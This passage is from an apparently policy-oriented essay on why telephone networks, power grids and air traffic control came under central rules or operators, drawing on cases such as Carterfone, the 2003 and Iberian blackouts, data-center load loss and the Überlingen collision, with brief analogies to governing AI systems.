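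The case led to the FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968). AT&T argued that it could not be responsible for the whole system without "absolute control" over the quality, installation and maintenance of every part. It also argued that outside equipment would divide that responsibility, and that the makers of such equipment would resist any network improvement that made their products obsolete.

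The FCC rejected both arguments. It saw no evidence that the risk was substantial, and it struck down the tariff for banning harmless devices along with harmful ones. AT&T could still set reasonable technical standards and exclude equipment that caused actual harm. If it improved the network, it could revise the standards, and manufacturers would have to keep up. The Supreme Court of California read the decision as requiring proof that a device harmed the network or probably would. Before the FCC's decision, AT&T could exclude a device without showing that it did any harm.

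AT&T then allowed customers to attach their own equipment, but only through a protective device that Bell supplied. The version for modems, which let computers communicate over telephone lines, cost $2 to $4 a month and did not allow automatic dialing or unattended answering, according to History of Computer Communications' *Computer Inquiry I and the Carterfone*. Bell's own modems could do both and did not need the device. The device may have protected the network, but it also made rival modems more expensive and less useful while the FCC was separately considering how far to regulate computing services.

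The FCC asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the technical dispute. Executives from AT&T and Bell Laboratories sat on its panel alongside engineers from computer companies. In *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970), the panel agreed with AT&T that uncontrolled connection would be harmful. Customers' equipment could put hazardous voltages on the lines, send signals that were too strong, or give the switches the wrong instructions.

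But the panel also concluded that engineers could specify these harms clearly enough for other manufacturers to avoid them. Either protective devices or an enforced program of standards and certification would be enough to prevent them, and the panel found no technical reason why either would significantly hold back innovation. A common rule could therefore address these harms, as it could the danger from unscreened airline bags.

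In 1975, the FCC chose certification, under rules known as Part 68. Manufacturers registered each model by showing that it met the technical requirements, and customers could then plug it directly into the network. Unregistered equipment still needed a protective device. The rules also applied to the telephone companies' own equipment. Part 68 covers only harm to the network, as the FCC later explained, and leaves the quality of the equipment to consumer law and the market. Published criteria had replaced a private company's power to decide what could connect, an approach that might also suit some AI systems.

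### Did the predicted harm appear?

There is little direct evidence on whether customers' equipment harmed telephone service, and the main study is ambiguous. In 1973, the national association of state utility regulators and 17 state commissions published their investigations of 1,523 problem cases involving customers' equipment and concluded that it had already made service worse. History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE* reports that the FCC reviewed the data five weeks later and found no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own.

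The FCC's comparison is more informative than a list of faults in outside equipment. The telephone companies' own equipment also caused problems, so such a list cannot show that outside equipment was any worse. But tariffs at the time required customers to connect their equipment through Bell's protective devices, so the data cannot show what would have happened without those devices.

At least one product, Phonemate's telephone answering machine, could damage the network in some circumstances because of a design mistake. The FCC had assumed that the machine's four batteries could not cause damage. AT&T agreed to supply protective circuitry, which Phonemate built into every machine. The case supports the panel on both points, that the danger was real and that engineers could remove it without banning outside equipment.

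The widespread disruption AT&T had warned of does not seem to have happened. In 2000, the FCC still required local telephone companies to accept registered equipment. It probably would not have done so if that equipment had been seriously disrupting the network.

Much of the dispute was about money. State regulators had let telephone companies charge more than cost for business equipment and extension phones, and used the difference to keep basic home service cheap. Competition in equipment threatened this arrangement. A dissenting judge in the 4th Circuit's *North Carolina Utilities Commission et al. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977) cited the state regulators' estimate that competition would cost consumers $360 million to $740 million a year by 1980. The majority upheld Part 68 and replied that states could fund the subsidy in other ways, for example by charging businesses more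 for their lines.

So state regulators had a political reason to support AT&T, whether or not outside equipment was dangerous. Federal regulators had been close to the company too. Bernard Strassburg, who ran the FCC's telephone bureau from 1963, later called the relationship "truly symbiotic," because the FCC used the monopoly to serve the public and shielded it from rivals in return. He still used the Carterfone case to open the network to outside equipment.

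### The breakup and the 1990 failure

The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, and under the settlement the company gave up its local telephone companies on January 1, 1984. AT&T's long-distance rivals had depended on those companies' networks to reach their customers. The local companies became seven regional ones, most of which still faced little competition for local calls. AT&T kept its long-distance network and its equipment business.

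Six years later, AT&T's long-distance network suffered a failure that had nothing to do with customers' equipment. The network still carried over 70% of the country's long-distance traffic, through 114 computer-controlled switches. Burke (1995), in *All Circuits are Busy Now*, describes a software upgrade in December 1989 that was meant to speed up the handling of certain messages between the switches. It put the same one-line mistake into all 114. On January 15, 1990, the mistake set off a chain reaction:

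1. A switch in New York detected a problem, told the others to stop sending it calls, and reset itself, which took a few seconds.
2. When it came back, it began to send out the calls that had built up. A second switch received the first message and started to update its records to show that New York was working again.
3. Another message from New York arrived less than ten milliseconds after the first. The second switch should have saved it for later. Instead, a misplaced "break" instruction made the program skip several steps and write over important data.
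4. Error-checking software noticed the damage and reset the second switch. Its backup processor took over, but it ran the same program and failed in the same way when another closely timed pair of messages arrived.
5. Once the second switch recovered, it sent out its own backlog of calls and triggered the same fault in others.

The original problem in New York was apparently minor. Burke says a routine test indicated that the switch was close to its load limit. *Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990) relays an AT&T director's explanation that a piece of equipment connected to the switch had developed a fault. Either way, the software meant to contain the problem spread it instead.

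The failure lasted about nine hours and blocked more than 50 million calls. About half of AT&T's long-distance calls did not connect (Sims, 1990, *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption*). Many businesses, banks and government offices were closed for the Martin Luther King Jr. holiday (*Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance*, New York Times), so the disruption could have been worse on an ordinary working day.

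AT&T had designed the network to survive the loss of any one switch, and each switch had a list of 14 possible routes for a call. This protected against separate breakdowns, but not against a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent components together. Divided responsibility was not to blame, because AT&T owned and ran all 114 switches, and this end-to-end control had even made it easier to install the same mistake in all of them.

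Some callers could get around the failure by placing calls through competing long-distance companies. But AT&T's operators at first refused to give out those companies' access numbers, as the chairman, Robert Allen, admitted in the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Reaches Out to Public and Apologizes for Breakdown* (1990). AT&T later told them to offer the numbers.

Networks with different owners can still fail this way if they all use the same software. In 1991, outages hit local telephone service in several parts of the country, including one that cut off a million Bell of Pennsylvania customers and others in California. Time's *Communications Disconnected* reports that investigators found the affected networks all used the same type of signaling system. Its manufacturer, DSC Communications, said flaws in its software had triggered the outages.

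## Why does the power grid have many owners but few operators?

No company has ever owned and run the power grid the way AT&T owned and ran most of the American telephone network. Nearly 3,000 utilities sell electricity in the United States, but only a few dozen control centers balance supply and demand. The largest operator, PJM Interconnection, runs the grid in all or part of 13 states without owning any power lines. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales. Its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) names more than 40 companies that own the lines PJM runs.

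In the early twentieth century, economics and politics determined who would own the grid. Central operation and binding reliability rules came later, for other reasons.

### Insull and the regional monopoly

Samuel Insull took over a small Chicago electricity company in 1892 and built it into Commonwealth Edison. He installed larger and larger generators, which made electricity more cheaply than small ones. Alternating current could carry the power far enough for one plant to serve a whole region.

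Insull also tried to keep his equipment running for more of the day. Suppose a power plant costs $100 a year for each kilowatt of capacity, whether or not it runs. If it runs at full output for only four hours a day, to supply evening lighting, each kilowatt-hour has to cover 6.8 cents of that cost. At twelve hours a day, the figure falls to 2.3 cents.

To keep the plant busy, Insull looked for customers who needed power at different times, such as streetcar companies, and offered them low rates. Suppose offices, streetcars and homes each need 10 MW (megawatts) at their own busiest hour, but only 2 MW at the busiest hours of the other two. One company could serve all three with 14 MW of generators, instead of the 30 MW that three separate companies would need.

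These savings favored one large system over several small ones, but not all of the savings required a single owner. In 1927, three utilities in Pennsylvania and New Jersey linked their networks and began sharing generators. Their pool later became PJM, and the utilities remained separate companies.

Insull also wanted legal protection, so in 1898 he urged other electricity executives to accept state price regulation in return for exclusive territories. Wisconsin and New York gave state commissions authority over electric companies in 1907, and most other states followed within about a decade.

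Knowledge Problem's *Is Our 20th-Century Grid Up to the Current Task?* gives two explanations for this bargain: commissions protected the public from monopoly prices, and utilities lobbied for regulation, as AT&T did, to keep out competitors. Regulation also steadied utilities' earnings and made their borrowing cheaper. Insull's career fits both explanations. So much of the cost of electricity went into plants and wires that cheaper borrowing mattered to customers too. His lobbying therefore does not show that the public lost from the bargain.

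Under the usual method of regulation, a utility recovers its operating costs and earns a return on its investment. A utility with $100 million of plant, an allowed return of 8% and operating costs of $30 million can collect $38 million a year. Another $10 million of wires adds $800,000 to its annual return, but software that gets more out of the existing wires may add almost nothing. Knowledge Problem argues that this bias toward building did less harm when the industry's main task was to expand.

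Electricity was also dangerous, but the danger mostly led to common rules. New York's fire insurers published wiring standards in 1881, and engineers, insurers and other groups agreed on a National Electrical Code in 1897. After several people died from contact with overhead wires, New York City crews tore many of them down in 1889. Edison, whose company sold direct current, used the deaths to argue for a ban on his rivals' alternating current. AT&T's later warnings about outside equipment also used a real hazard as an argument against competitors.

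American policy accepted local power monopolies but worked against a national one. By the 1920s, Insull and other financiers controlled utilities in many states through holding companies, which owned the utilities' shares. Insull's empire collapsed in 1932, and investors lost more than $2 billion, or nearly $50 billion today, according to Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act in 1935 to break up such holding companies. Federal and local governments also built public power systems and lent money to rural cooperatives, which added more owners.

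### The blackouts of 1965 and 2003

Neighboring utilities linked their lines to share power, which also made their systems depend on each other. All the generators on a connected alternating-current network turn in step, and when one line shuts off, its power moves to the remaining lines almost instantly.

On November 9, 1965, a protective relay near Niagara Falls shut off one of five lines carrying power toward Toronto. Engineers had set the relay to trip well below the line's capacity and had not raised the setting as flows grew. The other four lines overloaded and shut off within about three seconds, and the power surged into New York State instead. About 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario lost electricity, some for up to 13 hours.

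Congress considered a bill to give federal regulators authority over reliability but did not pass it. In 1968, the utilities formed their own council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). It worked with regional councils to write common operating standards, but it could not punish a utility for ignoring them. In the late 1990s, NERC asked for enforceable standards because companies that were starting to compete had less reason to cooperate.

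Congress had still not acted by August 14, 2003, when the largest blackout in North American history began in Ohio:

1. At 2:14 p.m., the alarm software in the control room of the utility FirstEnergy failed, and the operators did not realize it.
2. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of the company's high-voltage lines sagged into trees that it had allowed to grow too tall. All three lines were carrying less power than their rated limits.
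3. The regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator, could not see the danger clearly, because its own analysis software had not worked properly for most of the afternoon.
4. Just before 4:06, a fourth line overloaded and shut off. Within about seven minutes, the failure had spread through parts of eight states and Ontario.

The August 2003 blackout left about 50 million people without power, shut down 508 generating units and interrupted about 61,800 MW of demand. A joint US-Canadian task force concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before a fourth transmission line failed. The task force also found that FirstEnergy had violated several NERC standards, but nobody had the power to fine it.

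FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) explains that the Energy Policy Act of 2005 has FERC certify one organization to develop mandatory standards, which take effect once FERC approves them. FERC can also order the organization to address a particular problem. FERC certified NERC in 2006, and the first mandatory standards took effect in 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

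The grid has central rules without central ownership, and a reliability body for AI could follow the same pattern. The grid fits the safety explanation for central control better than anything in the telephone's history, because its rules followed accidents and left the owners in place. However, moving from voluntary to binding standards took four decades and a second major blackout, so an accident does not guarantee prompt control.

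### Competing generators on a shared network

From the 1990s, efficient gas turbines made competition among generators practical because they could produce cheap power without the enormous scale of older plants. Building a second set of wires was still wasteful, however, and a utility that owned both wires and power plants could keep out rival generators by refusing to carry their electricity or by charging them more.

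FERC's Order 888, issued in 1996, required utilities to carry other companies' power on the same terms as their own. But each utility's staff still ran its network and could favor its own plants in less obvious ways, so the order also encouraged independent system operators. Order 2000, issued in 1999, urged but did not require utilities to hand control of their lines to regional organizations that were independent of any company buying or selling power. System operators now serve about two-thirds of American electricity demand. In most of the Southeast and much of the West, utilities still run their own networks.

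A shared operator also helps because electricity sent from one company to another spreads over every available path and can overload a third company's line. Somebody has to check all the trades together, and rival generators are more likely to trust an operator that owns neither lines nor power plants.

Britain centralized the operation of its grid by another route. A public board created in 1926 built a national transmission grid and directed power stations it did not own. The government nationalized the industry in 1948 and privatized it from 1990. In 2024, it took the system operator back into public ownership but left the wires with private companies. The grid needed coordination throughout, but ownership changed with the politics and economics of each period.

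### Control by speed

Because local equipment reacts faster than a control room can, grids divide control into layers according to speed.

| Layer | Typical speed | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Local governors | Seconds | Equipment at each plant changes output when frequency changes |
| Central frequency correction | Minutes | A control center's computer adjusts selected plants |
| Dispatch | About every five minutes, with plans made hours ahead | The operator chooses which plants run, usually the cheapest that the network can safely use |

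The American grid runs at 60 hertz (Hz), or 60 cycles a second. When a large generator fails, the others slow down slightly and frequency falls. Governors on the remaining generators then increase output in proportion to the fall. Engineers describe the strength of this response by its "droop." At 5% droop, a 5% fall in frequency (3 Hz) would take a generator from zero to full output.

Suppose generators with a total capacity of 50,000 MW can respond, all at 5% droop and with room to increase their output, and the grid loses 1,000 MW of supply. Ignoring any change in demand, frequency settles lower by

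0.05 × 60 × (1,000 ÷ 50,000) = 0.06 Hz

The grid now runs at 59.94 Hz. Each generator has raised its output by 2% of its capacity without instructions from a central computer, so a 500 MW generator supplies an extra 10 MW. The governors stop the frequency from falling further but don't restore it. If it returned to 60 Hz, they would withdraw the extra power, so someone has to order a lasting increase elsewhere.

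Central frequency correction also works out whose job that is. Several operators often share one connected grid, and each calculates its "area control error," a measure of its own imbalance. In simplified form, the error is

(actual exports − scheduled exports) + B × (actual frequency − 60)

where B is the strength of the area's own governor response, in MW per Hz. Suppose the failed plant was in an area with 10,000 MW of the responding generators. Its governors supply 200 of the missing 1,000 MW, and the other 800 flows in from its neighbors. Its B is 10,000 ÷ 3, or about 3,333. The error is therefore −800 + 3,333 × (−0.06), which is about −1,000. For the neighbors together, it is 800 − 800 = 0. Only the area that lost the plant has to replace it, and each operator can work this out without a national control room.

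This arrangement partly resolves Perrow's dilemma, but it works only if the local settings, which engineers agree on in advance, suit the network.

### Surviving the loss of any one element

Operators also prepare for failures. The basic rule, often written N−1, is that a grid must survive the loss of any one element, such as a generator, line or transformer, without overloading the rest or starting a cascade. Suppose a city depends on two identical lines that can each carry 1,000 MW. The operator can send only 1,000 MW over the pair, because either line might have to carry everything alone. With three lines, the safe total is 2,000 MW. After a failure, the operator has to adjust the grid so that it can survive another.

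The rule is a strong reason for central operation because the owner of one line cannot tell whether the whole grid would survive losing it. That depends on what every other line and plant is doing. In Ohio in 2003, FirstEnergy's grid stopped meeting the rule after its first line hit a tree, but the operators did not know this and did nothing to restore the margin.

The rule offers less protection when one event disables several elements at once, or when equipment responds badly to an ordinary fault. Operators plan for some combined failures, but only those they have already identified.

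### The Iberian blackout of 2025

Spain had more central control than most of the United States when its grid failed on April 28, 2025. One company, Red Eléctrica, operated the national grid and owned the high-voltage network. The blackout was still the most severe in Europe in over 20 years, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators. Digital Substation reports that both countries affected, Spain and Portugal, lost all their demand (25,638 MW and 5,900 MW), and that full restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

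The trouble began with voltage, which depends partly on "reactive power." This is power that moves back and forth in an alternating-current network without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded lines produce it and raise the voltage. The 49 members of ENTSO-E's panel found several weaknesses in how Spain controlled it:

- Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they did not respond when voltage rose.
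- Some conventional plants did not provide the required voltage support, and they faced no financial penalty for this.
- Staff switched shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, by hand. At 12:32 p.m., only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.
- Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal. This left little margin before generators disconnected to protect themselves, and many had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid.

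The operators' response to an earlier problem also contributed. That morning, power on the European grid had begun to oscillate. The Spanish and French operators followed their agreed procedure and damped the oscillations. Their measures raised the voltage, but it stayed within limits. Low voltage during the oscillations had also required staff to disconnect reactors that they later needed. These side effects fit what Perrow called interactive complexity.

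The collapse took less than half a minute. At 12:32:57, plants producing 355 MW disconnected in Granada. Another 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 MW a second later. Each loss raised the voltage and caused more plants to disconnect. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had shut off. Automatic systems cut off customers to match the falling supply, but this could not stop a failure caused by high voltage, because removing demand tends to raise voltage.

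So central operation was not enough to prevent the Iberian blackout, even though the operator also owned the transmission lines. The operator depended on hundreds of plants it did not own, and the rules did not make those plants behave as the grid needed. It also relied on manual switching to handle a problem that developed in seconds. Damián Cortinas, the president of ENTSO-E, blamed voltage control, not renewable energy (PV Tech, *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*, 2026).

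The findings do not support breaking up central operation either. ENTSO-E (2026) recommends closer coordination, better monitoring, more data exchange and regulatory changes. Several of its other recommendations concern local equipment, such as better voltage control at power plants and more suitable protection settings. Separation also helped limit the damage. Apart from a small area of southern France that briefly lost power, the rest of the European grid had no disturbance.

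### What grid operators let AI decide

Much of the grid's control is already automatic, but most of this automation is not AI. Governors follow fixed settings, and conventional optimization software selects the cheapest safe combination of plants. *Critical Risks* (Mittelsteadt, 2024) found that AI was not yet widely used in power systems and listed forecasting, maintenance and balancing flexible demand among its likely uses. In 2019, for example, Google used AI to predict the output of its wind farms 36 hours ahead, which raised their revenue per megawatt-hour by 20%.

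Since then, grid operators have announced mostly advisory uses of AI. In 2025, PJM began working with Google on AI tools to help process new power plants' requests to connect to the grid, and California's operator planned a trial of generative AI to analyze reports of equipment outages. In both cases, people still decide what to do with the results. A bad forecast can lead an operator to schedule too little generation, but staff usually have hours to notice and correct the mistake.

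People also handled PJM's largest sudden loss of data-center demand, in July 2026. According to PJM, its operators and those at the utility Dominion controlled the grid through steps that included reducing generation and lowering the voltage. AI contributed more to the demand that day than to controlling the grid.

### Data centers that disconnect together

At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a mechanical failure shut off a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia. Protective equipment isolated the fault correctly, and the grid should have kept running almost normally. But nearby data centers detected the brief disturbance and switched 2,970 MW of demand to their own backup generators. The sudden drop in demand raised the grid's voltage, which caused a second group of data centers to disconnect another 1,099 MW.

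PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, a drop of about 3,800 MW. Losing demand raises frequency, the opposite of losing a generator. In the droop example, a drop this large would raise it by about 0.23 Hz if the generators could all reduce their output. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes, inside the 30 minutes that NERC allows, and reported no significant harm to reliability. Two similar events in the same area, in July 2024 and February 2025, each involved about 1,500 MW.

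The problem arose because many data centers reacted to the same fault in much the same way. Each one protected its own computers, but together they put other grid users at risk. This resembles the interdependent security problem, except that what protected each firm endangered its neighbors. The usual remedy is a "ride-through" standard, which requires equipment to stay connected through minor disturbances. PJM had faced the same problem with wind and solar plants and adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019.

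Regulators had started work on data centers before the July event. FERC's *Docket No. RM26-4-000* describes an October 2025 proposal from the energy secretary to reform how customers above 20 MW connect to the grid. In May 2026, NERC issued an alert that required responses from utilities and other companies it already regulated, as Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains. NERC could not direct the alert at most data centers because it did not regulate them.

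Six days before the July event, FERC ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards by the end of the year. In August, NERC (2026) proposed registering data-center owners and operators as regulated entities. Draft standards from NERC (2026) covered how data centers connect, what information they share with grid operators and how they coordinate their protective equipment. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the rules would apply to computing sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kV or more.

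*NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November. NERC's standards are not binding until FERC approves them, and the first set will not specify which changes in voltage or frequency a data center must ride through. PJM expects NERC to cover that in 2027. Texas already has its own ride-through standard, and the first sites built to it are about to open, according to *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (Cooper, 2026). Cooper, who runs the energy company ON.energy, argues that firm rules need not slow construction.

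Operators also have to decide how to connect new demand. PJM expected peak demand to grow by 32,000 MW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for 30,000 MW of that. Its plan would have let it cut power to large customers that had not arranged matching new generation. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC rejected most of this plan in October 2026, finding that it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory. Running the network does not entitle PJM to choose its customers or set whatever terms it likes.

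FERC's June 2026 orders told regional operators to justify or change their terms for large customers, but did not set a single national tariff (Willkie, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, 2026). Five operators replied in November with different plans (Patel, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, 2026). PJM proposed to study large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). Other operators focused on customers that can reduce their demand when the grid is short of power, or on rules for those that bring their own supply.

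## Why is air traffic control run by a single operator?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) directs American air traffic, writes the safety rules, and certifies aircraft designs and pilots. It also owns most of the control centers, but the planes belong to many thousands of companies and individuals. Air traffic control exists mainly to prevent collisions, so if safety concerns alone can lead to a single operator, they should have done so here.

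### From airline control rooms to a federal agency

The airlines started central control themselves. By the mid-1930s, several airlines were flying through cloud into the same airports, and each airline's dispatchers knew only where their own planes were. In December 1935, a group of airlines opened a joint control center at Newark, New Jersey. Centers in Chicago and Cleveland followed the next year. Controllers moved markers across a map, estimated when planes would reach the same point, and telephoned instructions to dispatchers and radio operators, who passed them on to the pilots.

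The airlines' agreement did not bind private or military pilots, who used the same routes, so an airline that cooperated was still in danger from anyone who did not, as with the unscreened airline bags. On July 6, 1936, the federal Bureau of Air Commerce took over the three centers. Congress had been criticizing the bureau since a 1935 airliner crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting, though that crash was not a collision. Most airport control towers stayed with local authorities until the Second World War.

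Twenty years later, federal controllers still covered only part of the sky. On June 30, 1956, a TWA Super Constellation and a United DC-7 left Los Angeles three minutes apart. The TWA crew asked to climb to 21,000 feet. Controllers refused because of the United plane, but let the crew fly 1,000 feet above the clouds, which took them to 21,000 feet anyway. A controller in Salt Lake City had reports showing that both planes would cross the same line at that height at about the same minute. He had no duty to warn them because they were in uncontrolled airspace, where pilots had to watch for each other. The planes collided over the Grand Canyon, and all 128 people on board died.

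In the spring of 1958, two collisions between airliners and military jets killed another 61 people. That August, Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act, which created the agency now called the FAA and put it in charge of safety rules and the airspace that civil and military aircraft shared. As with the grid, firms had first coordinated voluntarily, and accidents then led to stronger federal control. But Congress acted much faster on aviation, about two years after the Grand Canyon collision.

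The deregulation of airline fares makes the safety explanation more convincing. A separate agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled fares and routes. Many economists and politicians came to think that this protected airlines from competition, and in 1978 Congress began phasing out the agency. Congress kept federal control of air traffic and safety. If air traffic control had existed mainly to protect established airlines, it would probably have been challenged at the same time.

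### One controller for each block of sky

At cruising altitude, American controllers normally keep jets at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two airliners flying toward each other at 480 knots each would cover those 5 nautical miles in about 19 seconds, so controllers have to spot a conflict minutes ahead and decide which plane will move.

Suppose 20 aircraft share a block of airspace. They form 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs, any of which might conflict. If two rival companies each directed ten of the planes, each company would check the 45 pairs among its own planes. The other 100 pairs would have one plane from each company. The companies could share their planes' positions, but they would also have to agree on which plane should move, because if each told its own plane to climb, the two planes would still be at the same height.

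Dividing the sky by area avoids most of this problem. One controller, or a small team, handles all 190 pairs in a block and coordinates with others only about planes near its edge. Before handing a plane over to the next block, the controller must get the agreement of the controller there. Common rules also reduce conflicts. For example, planes heading east generally cruise at odd thousands of feet and planes heading west at even thousands.

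This reasoning calls for one operator in each block of airspace, but neighboring blocks can have different operators. Europe has more than 30 national operators, and a single center in Maastricht controls the upper airspace over parts of four countries. Even in the United States, private contractors run more than 250 airport towers under FAA supervision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Traffic Inc*. OPB's *Privatizing air traffic control* (2025) reports that these towers make up just over half of all federal towers and are mostly at smaller airports.

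In 1982, Robert Poole of the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, proposed that a non-profit corporation design and coordinate the American air traffic control system. For-profit contractors would run the facilities, with none running more than three. The government had fired more than 11,000 striking controllers the year before, and Poole wanted to make another nationwide strike less likely. Congress did not adopt the plan.

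One operator usually covers a whole country, more because of cost and politics than because of the need to keep planes apart. A second set of radars and control rooms over the same area would be wasteful, so air traffic control is probably also a natural monopoly. International law gives each country authority over its own airspace. Some decisions also affect more than one block of airspace. If a storm closes Chicago's runways, someone has to hold Chicago-bound planes on the ground in other cities.

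None of these reasons requires a single airline or aircraft maker. A controller must know where a plane is, where it is going and how fast it can turn or climb, and must be able to trust the pilot to follow instructions. Common standards for radios, position equipment, aircraft design and pilot training make this possible no matter who owns the plane. Airlines therefore compete for passengers in the same controlled airspace, and Boeing and Airbus compete to sell them planes.

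### Does it matter who owns the operator?

Ownership of the single national operator varies considerably between countries. Brookings' *Alternative governance models for the air traffic control system* describes three arrangements that give the operator independence while limiting its monopoly power. The United States has a fourth form of ownership, with a government agency as the operator.

| Owner | Example | Main source of money | Check on the monopoly |
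|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | FAA, United States | Taxes on tickets and fuel, and general funds | Congress sets the budget |
| Government corporation | DFS, Germany | User fees | Government ownership |
| For-profit company | NATS, United Kingdom | User fees | A regulator limits its return |
| Non-profit company | Nav Canada | User fees | Users dominate the board |

GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors, examined the operators of Australia, Canada, Germany, New Zealand and the United Kingdom after each began to run as a business. All five were still largely monopolies, under a separate safety regulator. The report found that safety had stayed the same or improved. In Canada, Germany and New Zealand, for example, planes came too close to each other less often. All five also took steps to control costs, but they charged private pilots more, and some raised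 or planned to raise charges for small or remote communities.

The evidence that the new owners caused these improvements is weak. GAO acknowledged that it generally could not compare performance before and after the change, because the earlier government operators had often not collected comparable data. It also chose the five countries as illustrations, so they may not represent the others that had made the change. Twelve years later, the Congressional Research Service found no conclusive evidence that any ownership model was better or worse on safety, cost-effectiveness or service, though it found that some corporate operators had done better because they could borrow for large projects and introduce technology faster.

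The American debate focuses mostly on Nav Canada, the non-profit company that bought Canada's air traffic control system from the government in 1996. National Review's *Time to Privatize Air Traffic Control* (2026), an editorial favoring the Canadian model, points out that Nav Canada completed most of its switch from copper wires to fiber-optic cables in 18 months. The FAA has been working on the same switch for 25 years. Nav Canada can issue bonds for such a project and repay them from fees, while the FAA depends on annual votes in Congress.

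The FAA's record with large projects is poor. EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports that GAO found limited progress over 20 years in the agency's previous modernization program. The new program had no full cost estimate and no master schedule. But the FAA has a much larger job. It had more than 14,000 controllers in 2017, compared with about 2,300 at Nav Canada in GAO's earlier study. The Transportation Department inspector general's audit, *There Are Significant Differences Between FAA and Foreign Countries' Processes*, adds that the foreign operators it examined did not take on large modernization programs or much research. Some of the difference in cost may therefore be due to the FAA's wider range of work.

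Opponents of the Canadian model cite a shortage of controllers and a 2023 report in which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, lowered Canada's safety grade. ICAO's audits assess how well governments oversee aviation, so the grade reflects the performance of Canada's regulator more than that of Nav Canada. The lower grade is still a useful warning, because a country that separates the operator from the regulator needs a competent regulator.

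Some of the disagreement is about incentives. In *Privatize Air Traffic Control, Redux*, Tabarrok (2026) argues that airlines bear the cost when the American system fails but have almost no say in how it is run. Hiring private contractors does not change this, because the government remains in charge. In *Ground stop shows why air traffic control should be run as a public utility*, Poole (2026) uses "public utility" for a similar reform, which would move the system out of the FAA but keep a single operator.

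### Collision avoidance and the Überlingen accident

Airliners also carry a last defense against collision that does not depend on controllers. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) sends radio queries to nearby aircraft about once a second and uses the replies to calculate their distance, height and closing speed. Two planes 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 960 knots would collide in 30 seconds. At roughly that point, after the equipment on the two planes has exchanged messages to coordinate, one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other hears an instruction to descend.

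Congress required large airliners to carry TCAS, a collision-avoidance system, after a midair collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986. TCAS operates on each plane without a control center, but central rules require the planes to use compatible equipment.

For years, the rules were unclear about what a crew should do if TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, and a controller gave conflicting instructions. Late on July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo plane were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Skyguide, the Swiss operator, controlled that airspace from Zurich, where one controller was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance technicians had switched off the main telephone lines and part of the conflict-warning software, and the backup line did not work. Controllers in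 Karlsruhe, Germany, saw the danger but could not reach Zurich by phone.

About 43 seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev crew followed the controller, who did not know about the TCAS instructions and repeated the order to descend. Both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

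German investigators concluded in 2004 that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev crew had gone against TCAS. They also blamed Skyguide for tolerating the staffing arrangement, and found that the guidance on TCAS was incomplete and partly contradictory. Seventeen months before the accident, two Japan Airlines jets had already nearly collided after one crew followed a controller instead of TCAS.

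ICAO then made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise. In the last half-minute before a possible collision, TCAS has newer information than the controller and has already coordinated the two planes' movements. The controller remains in charge the rest of the time. This is a practical answer to Perrow's dilemma, at least for dangers that engineers can define in advance, because local equipment can safely overrule central control if everyone knows beforehand when it will do so.

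### When the central system fails

Controllers depend on shared computer and communication systems, and a failure in one can stop flights across a whole country. Three large failures have occurred since the start of 2023. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) gives the FAA's figures for the most recent one.

| Date | System | Duration | Flights affected |
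|---|---|---|---|
| January 11, 2023 | FAA notices to pilots | Departures stopped for about 90 minutes | More than 1,300 canceled and about 10,000 delayed |
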